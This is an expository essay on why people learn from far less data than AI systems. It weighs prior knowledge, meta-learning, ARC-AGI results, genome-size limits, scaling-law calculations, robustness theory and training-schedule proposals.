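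The main game was still too hard for the program, so the researchers tested it on a smaller one. Forty people finished the smaller game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty, who played it with unhelpful textures, took about 2 minutes and 6,500 actions. The program needed roughly 4 million actions for either version, or about 22 hours of play at the human rate.

In further versions of the small game, hiding meaning, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. This suggests that the disguises slowed people down by making their knowledge useless, and not by making the screen harder to process. Hiding similarity did nearly double the number of actions the program needed. Dubey and colleagues think this is because it used a convolutional network, whose design already treats things that look alike in the same way. (The averages include only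 training runs that succeeded.)

People took about 11 times as long when the visual cues were hidden, whereas the program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people on the small game. Twenty minutes of human play is only about 60,000 actions, while the program took 4 million on an easier game. The two games are too different for an exact calculation, but knowledge of what things look like seems to explain only part of the gap.

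Prior knowledge could still explain the rest, because the players kept a lot of it. In the 20-minute version, things still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the figure left. Players also knew that games have goals, and that moving up or to the right usually means progress. The researchers made a harder version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely difficult themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. No adult could play without any useful knowledge, so this kind of experiment can't isolate people's learning ability.

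Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### Invented instructions

Games mostly test what people know about objects and space. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested whether people and networks can learn rules and combine them in new ways. For instance, someone who understands "dax" and learns what "twice" means should understand "dax twice" without further examples. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability.

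In Lake and Baroni's experiment, 25 people learned a made-up language whose instructions stood for rows of coloured circles. Some words named a colour, and others worked like functions. For example, "fep" meant that the previous colour appeared three times, and "kiki" swapped the order of what came before and after it. Participants saw 14 instructions with their answers and then had to answer 10 new ones. They got 80.7% exactly right, and 72.5% of those that needed a longer answer than any they had studied.

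The network was a standard transformer, but it had been trained on a long series of similar tasks. The words meant something different in each task, so to do well the network had to work out their meanings from the examples in that task. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn. With its weights fixed, the network took the same test as the participants and got 82.4% right, and 77.8% of the longer answers. A New York University press release by Devitt reports that people and this network both did better than the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

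This result refutes the strong claim that a standard network can't combine rules systematically. But the network had practised exactly this kind of task many times, and the participants had not. The participants had arguably practised too, by spending years combining words in their own language. That practice was much less specific to the test, and the two kinds are hard to compare.

The network also made errors like people's, but this is weak evidence that it learned as people do, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included such errors in its training answers. One example was assuming that each word names one colour. They acknowledge that the network does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it was not trained on. On two standard benchmarks, it failed when the new cases were longer or more deeply nested than those in training.

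Practice on many tasks can therefore give a network a useful prior for new ones. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a review, describes a formal link between this kind of training and Bayesian inference. So a learner that seems to have a better way of learning may just have a better prior, acquired from earlier tasks.

### Puzzles meant to need little knowledge

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that everyone would have the same starting point. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to reflect a shape or make blocks fall to the bottom. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

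A network trained from scratch doesn't have this basic knowledge, and supplying it makes a large difference. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each puzzle as turning one picture into another. They trained a network with 18 million weights only on ARC puzzles. For each new puzzle, they trained it further on the few given examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them.

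A basic version solved about 27% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It rose to 54.5% once the researchers had built in some facts about pictures:

- Positions have two dimensions.
- Neighbouring cells belong together.
- A rule still holds when the pattern moves or changes size. (Changes of size alone were worth 6.2 percentage points.)

A combination of several networks reached 60.4%, next to an average of 60.2% for people.

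About half of the single network's score therefore depended on visual priors, which people bring to the puzzles without noticing. These priors were much less useful on ARC-AGI-2, where the same combination of networks solved only 11.1%. They seem necessary for a small network to do well, but they are not enough for the harder puzzles. Priors can also come from training rather than from an engineer. Many large language models read the grids as text, so they must have learned what they need that way.

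ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, came out in March 2026 and is closer to Dubey and colleagues' experiment. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions or a stated goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 of them, and every leading model scored below 1%. The score for each level compares the number of actions:

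score = (actions by a good human player / actions by the AI)², up to a maximum of 1.

The good human player is the second best of ten people new to the game. If that player needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1% for the level. An ordinary person who needs 15 would score 44%, so the average person would also score well below 100%.

Scores rose quickly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results published on 4 December.

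| Test | People | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 60.2% on average, 98% at best | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% at best | 91.25% (Fields Model, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | solved every game | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, model keeps its reasoning | solved every game | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

The comparison is rough because people and models did not always get the same puzzles. In the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while in the second it keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much the second set-up helped an earlier model. This set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but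 the ARC Prize organisers use the standard one to compare companies' models on equal terms.

Current models can also learn these games in very few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found in September that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand as it discovered them. In 2018, a program without prior knowledge needed over a thousand times as many actions as people on a simple game. GPT-6 Astra has an enormous amount of prior knowledge. Learning methods also changed in the eight years between the two results, but the contrast fits the view that much of people's speed in new games comes from what they already know.

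Part of the improvement may be specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model to finish development after the test's format became public. The Decoder's July article also reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private test with similar puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with the model having been trained on games of this type. If it was, Opus 5 resembled Lake and Baroni's network, which had learned to learn one kind of task.

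### Sutskever's argument from mathematics and coding

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that inherited knowledge can't fully explain how well people learn. He accepts that explanation for seeing, hearing and moving, because our ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years, which gave evolution time to supply a very good prior. Sutskever remembers that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and has seen little variety. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they can already see that well when they start.

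People learn mathematics and programming reliably and from few examples, even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people may have "better machine learning, period".

Sutskever suggests that people learn better partly because they have a good value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the outcome is known. A learner driver notices immediately that a turn went badly, without waiting for an examiner, whereas many AI systems learn only from a grade at the end of a long task. Sutskever thinks that evolution gave people emotions that shape this estimate. He has further ideas about the underlying principle but declined to discuss them. He also mentioned that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the human method harder to copy.

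People may be able to learn new skills from little experience because those skills mostly reuse old ones. Someone who learns to program at 18 can already read, follow a recipe, plan a journey and keep track of several objects at once. People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, and presumably kept the forms they found learnable.

People also learn to recognise new objects quickly. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes the possibility that people recognise a new kind of object after one or two examples by making small adjustments to visual features they already have. In one benchmark, researchers also let networks learn new objects from existing features, taken from an already trained network. With fewer than ten examples, people still learned faster than the best network. So reusing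 features may explain part of people's speed, but the networks either had worse features or made worse use of them.

Sutskever's argument rules out a detailed inherited prior for algebra or Python, but people might still have either a better general method of learning or general knowledge about objects, causes and other people's intentions that is useful almost everywhere. Telling these explanations apart would require a new skill for which people's existing knowledge is no help. Dubey and colleagues' disguised games come closer to such a test. People became much slower as their knowledge became useless, which supports the idea that they normally reuse it, but they could still learn, which is compatible with Sutskever's view that they have a better general method.

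### How much a genome can supply

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that animal behaviour depends mostly on inherited structure. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. These animals have too little experience for any learning method to produce such behaviour.

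The genome is nevertheless far too small to describe a human brain connection by connection. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry 2 bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or roughly 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list would need

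10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

Listing every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing them all would take fewer than 60,000 bits, so the worm's genome could specify every connection.

Zador concludes that the human genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. He calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be an advantage, because the genome has room only for compact, general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have similar wiring. A young rat forms a mental map the first time it explores outside the nest because the ability to make maps is innate, but the content of each map comes from experience.

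On this view, a person's learning is the inner of two loops, and the outer loop is evolution, which has selected brains over hundreds of millions of years. Training a network from scratch has to replace both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". Lake and Baroni's network also had two loops, with practice on many tasks in the outer one and 14 examples to learn from in the inner one. But the network kept all its weights from the outer loop, whereas an animal inherits only what fits in the genome.

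Priors of the kind that Hu and colleagues used take only a few lines of code, so the genome, at about a gigabyte, has plenty of room for inherited knowledge about objects and space. Its size does make it implausible that people inherit large amounts of detail on any subject.

Zador also comes closest to answering Sutskever. Modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years, and there is no evidence that their brains use any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Language and reasoning may therefore be "relatively easy to achieve" for a brain that already has the older abilities. Zador infers this from how recently these skills appeared, and he doesn't show which older abilities mathematics would build on.

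Sutskever's and Zador's explanations of why people learn so well both involve something innate, because evolution must have produced even a better method of learning. But Zador expects the explanation to lie in the wiring a brain has before it learns anything, while Sutskever expects it to lie in how the brain changes with experience.

### The evidence from 2026

Sutskever chose mathematics and coding as the areas where the human advantage is most revealing, but AI systems have since become very good at both. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

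These results show what a system can do after training, whereas Sutskever's claim is about how much training it needs. A model that has read far more mathematics than any person has could still learn more slowly than people do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines, but scored so low on ARC-AGI-3's simple games that OpenAI was puzzled. The set-up explained part of the low score, which roughly tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

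Still, the proofs are some evidence about learning. Nobody could have taught the systems how to solve these problems, so they had to find out which approaches failed as they worked. Even with a program to check their steps, this requires some ability to judge unfinished work, which Sutskever had suggested is a weakness of models.

In 2025, Sutskever thought robots were far from being able to learn a new physical skill in the real world as quickly as a person does. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a general-purpose model that controls robots in tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. In a simulated test with a two-armed robot, the model did better than most systems built for controlling robots. This shows a model reusing older abilities for a new skill, as the reply to Sutskever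 supposes people do, though it doesn't show that the model learns movements as fast as people do.

Evidence on the other side comes from ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss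 the most important findings.

This fits Sutskever's description of a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and does brilliantly in competitions, but less well in a career than one who practised for 100. However, Epoch's test also measures performance rather than learning. Epoch's employees have had time to find out what their colleagues consider good work. A model starts each task without that knowledge, and a new employee might also do badly on the first day for the same reason.

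### Doing well and learning well

Suppose a person and a model both practise an unfamiliar task for ten hours. The person's score rises from 20% to 70%, and the model's from 60% to 75%. The model scores higher throughout, but the person improves by 50 points and the model by 15. Part of this gap arises because the model had less room to improve, so a fair comparison also needs tasks on which both start at about the same level.

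ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to such a test, because its players start without the rules and every action counts toward their score. The best models now learn a new game in about as few actions as people do. But the games are short, and a model's weights don't change while it plays, so what it learns stays in its notes or stored reasoning. Sutskever has learning over a longer period in mind when he compares the system he hopes to build to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but could learn any job.

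Epoch's tasks could be used to test that longer kind of learning. A model and a new employee would each do the same kind of task ten times and get the same comments from a supervisor after every attempt. If the employee's tenth report were much better than the first and the model's were not, Sutskever would have better evidence than any single score can provide. If both improved equally, the gap Epoch found would look more like a lack of job experience.

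## Whether size and training regime explain the human advantage

People may learn from little data because they have a better learning method, as Sutskever suspects, or because they have a much larger network. The brain has more connections than any artificial network has weights, and larger networks usually need fewer examples to reach the same score. Researchers have measured how a language model's loss depends on its size and the amount of training data, so we can estimate how much of the human advantage size could explain.

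### Words, synapses and weights

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is at least 50,000 and perhaps a million times as much language as a person gets.

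The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is about 20 times larger than these models.

Nobody knows how many weights one synapse is equivalent to. Some findings in neuroscience suggest thousands. Gwern finds this hard to reconcile with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, because the brain would then be at least 100,000 times the size of GPT-3, yet GPT-3 seems to contain more than 1/100,000 of a person's knowledge.

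### Counting what a child sees

Children also see, hear and touch things, and this could make up for the missing text. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and recordings from guinea pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so one eye would deliver

10⁶ × 10 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁵ bits.

Storing 40 trillion tokens at 16 bits each takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received about three times as much data as a model does in a large training run. Patel, however, thinks that everything a person senses before adulthood is worth only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean that the model has received far more data.

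The estimates differ so much because most sensory data is redundant. A room looks almost the same from one second to the next, which is why Gwern calls the raw bit rate meaningless. The predictable part is hard to subtract, because how predictable a scene is depends on what the viewer already knows.

People born blind provide better evidence than any of these counts, because they receive no visual input yet are about as intelligent as everyone else. Vision therefore can't be the main reason people learn to speak and reason from so little text. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point about deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but offers no measurement. A conversation in sign language also conveys as much as a spoken one.

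Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Gwern notes that adding images to their training has done little to change how quickly they improve with more data. If text-only models mainly lacked sights and sounds, adding images should greatly reduce the amount of text they need.

None of this shows how much visual experience a person needs to recognise a cow in fog, since a person born blind never has to do that. A child's years of looking at things still count as training for robust vision, and they are very hard to compare with a set of labelled photographs.

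### How much data a larger model saves

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

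E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. A model is compute-optimal if no other split of its budget would give a lower loss. To find that split, one replaces D with C/(6N) and sets the derivative of L with respect to N to zero, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out. The result is

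αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In a compute-optimal model, the size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together make

(1 + β/α) · B/D^β.

Now give the model unlimited weights, so that the size term disappears. A smaller dataset D′ gives the same loss as before if

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β,

and solving for the saving in data gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

A model 20 times as large, comparable to the brain if each synapse counts as one weight, would need about 4.5 times less data. Even an infinitely large model would need only 8.5 times less. Patel rounds this limit to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, since they use thousands to millions of times less data than these models.

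The exact constants matter little here. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and estimated exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which give a limit of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a single exponent of 0.353 for both terms, which also gives 7.1. Much smaller exponents would change the conclusion, since two exponents of 0.064 would give a 50,000-fold saving, so Patel is wrong to say that no choice of constants would. But the exponents in all three fits are close to a third.

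The saving from adding weights depends more on the starting point, and it is smallest for the largest models. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Under the corrected law, a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens has a large size term, so unlimited weights would save it a factor of about 170. For a model with 5 trillion weights and 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the saving is only a factor of 3 to 8.

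### Using the law far outside its data

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had about 20 training tokens per weight. A person has about two words per million synapses, so applying the scaling law to a brain is an enormous extrapolation. The law fitted badly even where Hoffmann and colleagues' data were scarcest. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar computing power. At the other extreme, models trained on very many tokens per weight learn more slowly than scaling laws predict, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024).

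Adding the two terms separately also implies that a shortage of data hurts small and large models equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained for several passes over 100 to 400 million tokens of text. The shortage hurt large models more, so extra size helped less when data were scarce.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula in which extra size can do harm:

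L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ.

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, D is the number of different training examples, and T is the number including repeats. The last part of h represents overfitting and grows with the size of the model. According to this formula, the loss on a fixed dataset therefore falls as the model grows, reaches a minimum and then rises again, and an infinitely large model would learn nothing. For 60,000 handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 weights.

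That prediction depends on how the model is trained, and Bryant and Liu fitted each set of constants to one training recipe. Weight decay, for example, keeps shrinking the weights during training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising it to ten times the standard setting cut the measured tendency to overfit by about 70%.

The closest test of the size explanation is by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, who trained models on 200 million tokens, about as many as the words a person meets by adulthood. With the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised the weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual amount, and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the text for each size. Now every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed

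L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions. The loss therefore approaches 3.43 however large the model gets. The usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to reach that loss.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped more. With unlimited models of unlimited size, the estimated saving was a factor of 5.17. Both figures are extrapolations, but the models that Kim and colleagues trained came fairly close, with factors of 2.09 for the largest single model and 3.75 for five of them together. The formula is based on only four model sizes, all at least 70,000 times smaller than a brain at one weight per synapse, so the trend could change before models reach brain size, but nothing in these results suggests a saving by a factor of thousands.

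Loss may also be the wrong measure for comparing people with models. Gwern notes that even small language models seem to predict the next word better than people do. If so, people don't reach a leading model's loss after reading 200 million words, or any number. They do better on some other measure that the scaling law doesn't describe, such as judging what follows from what they have read. The law also applies only to text from the same source as the training text. A model could match a person's loss and sample efficiency on such text and still fail a familiar riddle with one detail changed.

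### Priors, planning and practice

A more optimistic explanation attributes the gap to a combination of size, prior knowledge and planning with a world model. Dubey and colleagues used disguised games to show how useful prior knowledge is. A world model is a learned simulation in which a system can try out actions without performing them.

World models reduce the experience needed to learn games. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a world model, had the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games. Its average score, relative to human scores, was above the human level, and it beat the human score on 15 games. It did very badly on some of the others. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore, it scored about 100, while the human score was nearly 70,000. Prior knowledge of what is worth exploring probably explains much of that difference, so the effects of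 world models and prior knowledge are hard to separate.

Patel doubts that priors are enough to explain the human advantage, because a language model that has finished its general training should have plenty of them, yet it still needs a lot of data to learn a new skill. For each skill, hundreds of experts may write worked examples and grading rules, and the model may then attempt every task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less instruction.

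This objection is strong for skills stored in the weights, but weaker for what a model learns while working on a task. Models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and the best ones now learn the ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few moves as people. So the amount of additional data a model needs to learn a new skill depends a good deal on whether the skill has to last beyond the current task.

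Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with millions of hours of training data is unfair, because the teenager also has life experience. A fairer comparison, Byrnes suggests, is with a general learning program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learns to drive in 30 hours. Using such a program would have been much easier than what the makers of self-driving cars did, so presumably nobody has one.

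One reply is that the program would be too large for a car. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. But researchers could still have demonstrated the program in a data centre. A defender has to add either that the demonstration would cost too much or that some of the methods it needs are still missing, and the second answer concedes part of Byrnes's point.

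Byrnes also argues that imagined practice should be counted. The chess and Go program AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had learned the rules from only 100 real games and imagined the rest, the 40 million would still be important to understanding how it learned. A person playing chess in their head is hardly paying attention to anything else, so imagined games take time that could have gone to real experience. A system that practises in a world model could therefore need as little real data as a person but vastly more practice.

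Priors seem the most promising of the three explanations for human robustness. Planning and size let a learner get more out of its examples, but if every cow in those examples stands on grass, neither can reveal that the grass is irrelevant.

### Why a robust network may have to be large

Size could also affect robustness directly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that a network needs far more weights to fit its data smoothly than to fit them at all. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the network's output per unit of change in its input. If the constant is large, a tiny change to a picture can have a large effect on the answer.

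Take n training examples with d input values each and a model with p weights. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level it fits. With about n weights, an exact fit is possible, but the constant is at least around √d. To bring it down to around 1, the model needs about n · d weights.

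CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so n · d is about 154 million. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network, which has 1.6 million weights, fitted random labels on those images, so by this formula its Lipschitz constant should be at least about 10.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise that the inputs can't predict. Without noise, a small model might happen to contain a smooth function that is exactly right.
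- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them takes nearly the same value on most inputs. This holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and for mixtures of such distributions, but nobody has proved it for photographs.
- Small changes to the weights change the model's output only slightly, and the weights are not astronomically large.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen without seeing the labels. Isoperimetry prevents this function from being clearly positive on many inputs and clearly negative on many others, so the chance that it fits n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L²,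 which rearranges to the formula above.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that n · (d + 1) weights are enough. Their construction stores every training example and puts a smooth bump around it, whose height is the example's label. Its answers don't change suddenly when someone alters a stored picture slightly, but, like a lookup table, it gives no useful answer for a cow that isn't close to any stored one. The law concerns only small changes to the training examples, so a network can satisfy it without generalising at all.

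The network size needed for real photographs is uncertain because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. In a discussion they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke assume that this effective number of dimensions is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, and estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion weights. The robust classifiers of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

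A brain with 100 trillion synapses is well above that estimate, so the law is consistent with the idea that people are robust partly because their brains are large. But the law sets only a minimum size, which rises in proportion to the number of training pictures. It also applies only to a model that fits noise, so it need not apply to a network that stops training before that point. Nakkiran's network, for example, stayed robust until it had fitted the wrong labels.

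Later work has tried to relax Bubeck and Sellke's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) looks at other kinds of data, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) looks at classifiers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) looks at two-layer networks with weights of any size, a case Bubeck and Sellke left open because their proof limits the size of the weights.

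### Gwern's proposal: large networks and violent training

Gwern combines the argument from size with one about training. In this proposal, the brain is a hugely overparameterised network that learns from a small, varied set of experiences at a high learning rate, so each example changes the weights a lot. Gwern thinks this combination would push the network out of memorised solutions until it reaches a general one.

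A high learning rate can throw a network out of a solution if the loss rises steeply around it. Suppose that near a solution the loss is hw²/2, where w is the distance from the lowest point and h is the curvature. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes w to

(1 − ηh) · w.

If the learning rate η is 0.1 and the curvature h is 5, each step halves the network's distance from the minimum, and the network settles there. If h is 50, each step multiplies the distance by −4, so the network moves further away each time, on alternating sides. The network can stay at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2/η, which is 20 in this example. Researchers call the escape from a sharper minimum a catapult.

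Gwern expects memorised solutions to lie in narrow valleys in the loss landscape, because storing many separate facts requires precise weights. A general rule can be written into the weights in many ways, so its valley should be wide. Training would alternate between high learning rates, which move the network to a new valley, and low ones, which let it settle there. The network has to be very large so that smooth paths connect solutions and so that, in line with Bubeck and Sellke's law, it can draw smooth boundaries between classes.

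The proposal would connect several facts about people that seem unrelated. People would resist adversarial changes because their boundaries are smooth. They would forget most of what they read, and most of early childhood, because weights that keep changing can't store details. Children would develop in stages, with temporary bursts of mistakes, just as a network's loss jumps whenever the learning rate goes up. The brain would shrink its connections during sleep, as weight decay shrinks a network's weights. Savants, some of whom remember whole books but struggle to explain a proverb, would have brains that stay closer to the memorised solution.

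The idea is attractive because it explains so much, but most of these facts were already known when it was proposed, and they have other possible explanations. Gwern himself rates the proposal "unlikely".

The idea can be tested. One could train small language models on arithmetic and test them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, since memorised tricks work well on ordinary ones. If the idea is right, models trained with repeated bursts of high learning rate should improve faster on the hard problems as they grow, even if they start out worse. Another test would be to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for a long time with such a schedule, then measure how well it resists adversarial attacks. Gwern argues that few other theories would predict much gain in adversarial robustness from an odd learning rate schedule alone. The full-scale test would be to train a language model with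 more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words.

Kim and colleagues' experiment resembles a small version of that last test, and Gwern cites it as consistent with the proposal. Very large models, strong weight decay and repeated passes got more out of 200 million tokens. But the gains were gradual, with no sudden switch from memorising to generalising, and the largest models worked best with lower learning rates than smaller ones. Kim and colleagues measured loss and ordinary benchmarks, not robustness to attacks or unusual inputs.

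The proposal also has a problem that a larger experiment wouldn't fix. If all the training cows stand on grass, the valley for "green means cow" may be as wide as the one for the rule based on shape, and a high learning rate gives no way to tell which rule is right. Gwern would avoid this by making the training data as diverse as possible, but the diversity would then account for much of the robustness. Width is also an unreliable guide to generality. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every output the same but changes how steeply the loss rises around the solution.

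### Changing what comes first

People also receive visual data in a different order from networks. Newborns have blurred vision and see contrast poorly, and their sight takes years to reach adult sharpness. A network trained on pictures that sharpen in the same order, sometimes called a developmental visual diet, would have to start with large shapes because the early pictures would lack fine texture. If this reliance on shape lasted, the network might keep using shape after the texture appeared.

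An experimenter would have to rule out simpler causes before crediting any improvement to the order of training. The network would also have seen many blurred pictures, and networks trained on one distortion get very good at that distortion without becoming robust in general. Training a second network on the same blurred and sharp pictures in random order would separate the effect of order from the effect of seeing blur. Wolff and colleagues found that slightly blurring the test pictures was enough to give an ordinary network a human-like preference for shape, so a second comparison is needed. A network trained first on blurred pictures should do better than an ordinary network whose test pictures are blurred in this way.

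Language models can also start with simpler data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) briefly trained models on abstract data generated by simple procedures before giving them any ordinary text. These models then matched standard ones with 66% as much text, or with 75% as much data when the second stage used computer code. The abstract data contained no language, but the models apparently learned something from it that helps with language.

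Xu and colleagues trained models on each passage alongside a copy with random words hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, and it lowered the loss more in large models than in small ones.

Developers of large models have had little reason to look for ways to train on less text while fresh text was plentiful, so there may be more to find. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, eight copies of an existing model, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together scored 40.6% on mathematics tests. A single copy trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

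The savings measured on small datasets are modest compared with the human advantage. The measured factors are 5.17 for unlimited size and averaging, 1.3 for hidden words and 1.5 for abstract data. If these multiplied, which nobody has shown, they would cut the text needed by a factor of about 10, but the leading models use at least 50,000 times as much text as a person.
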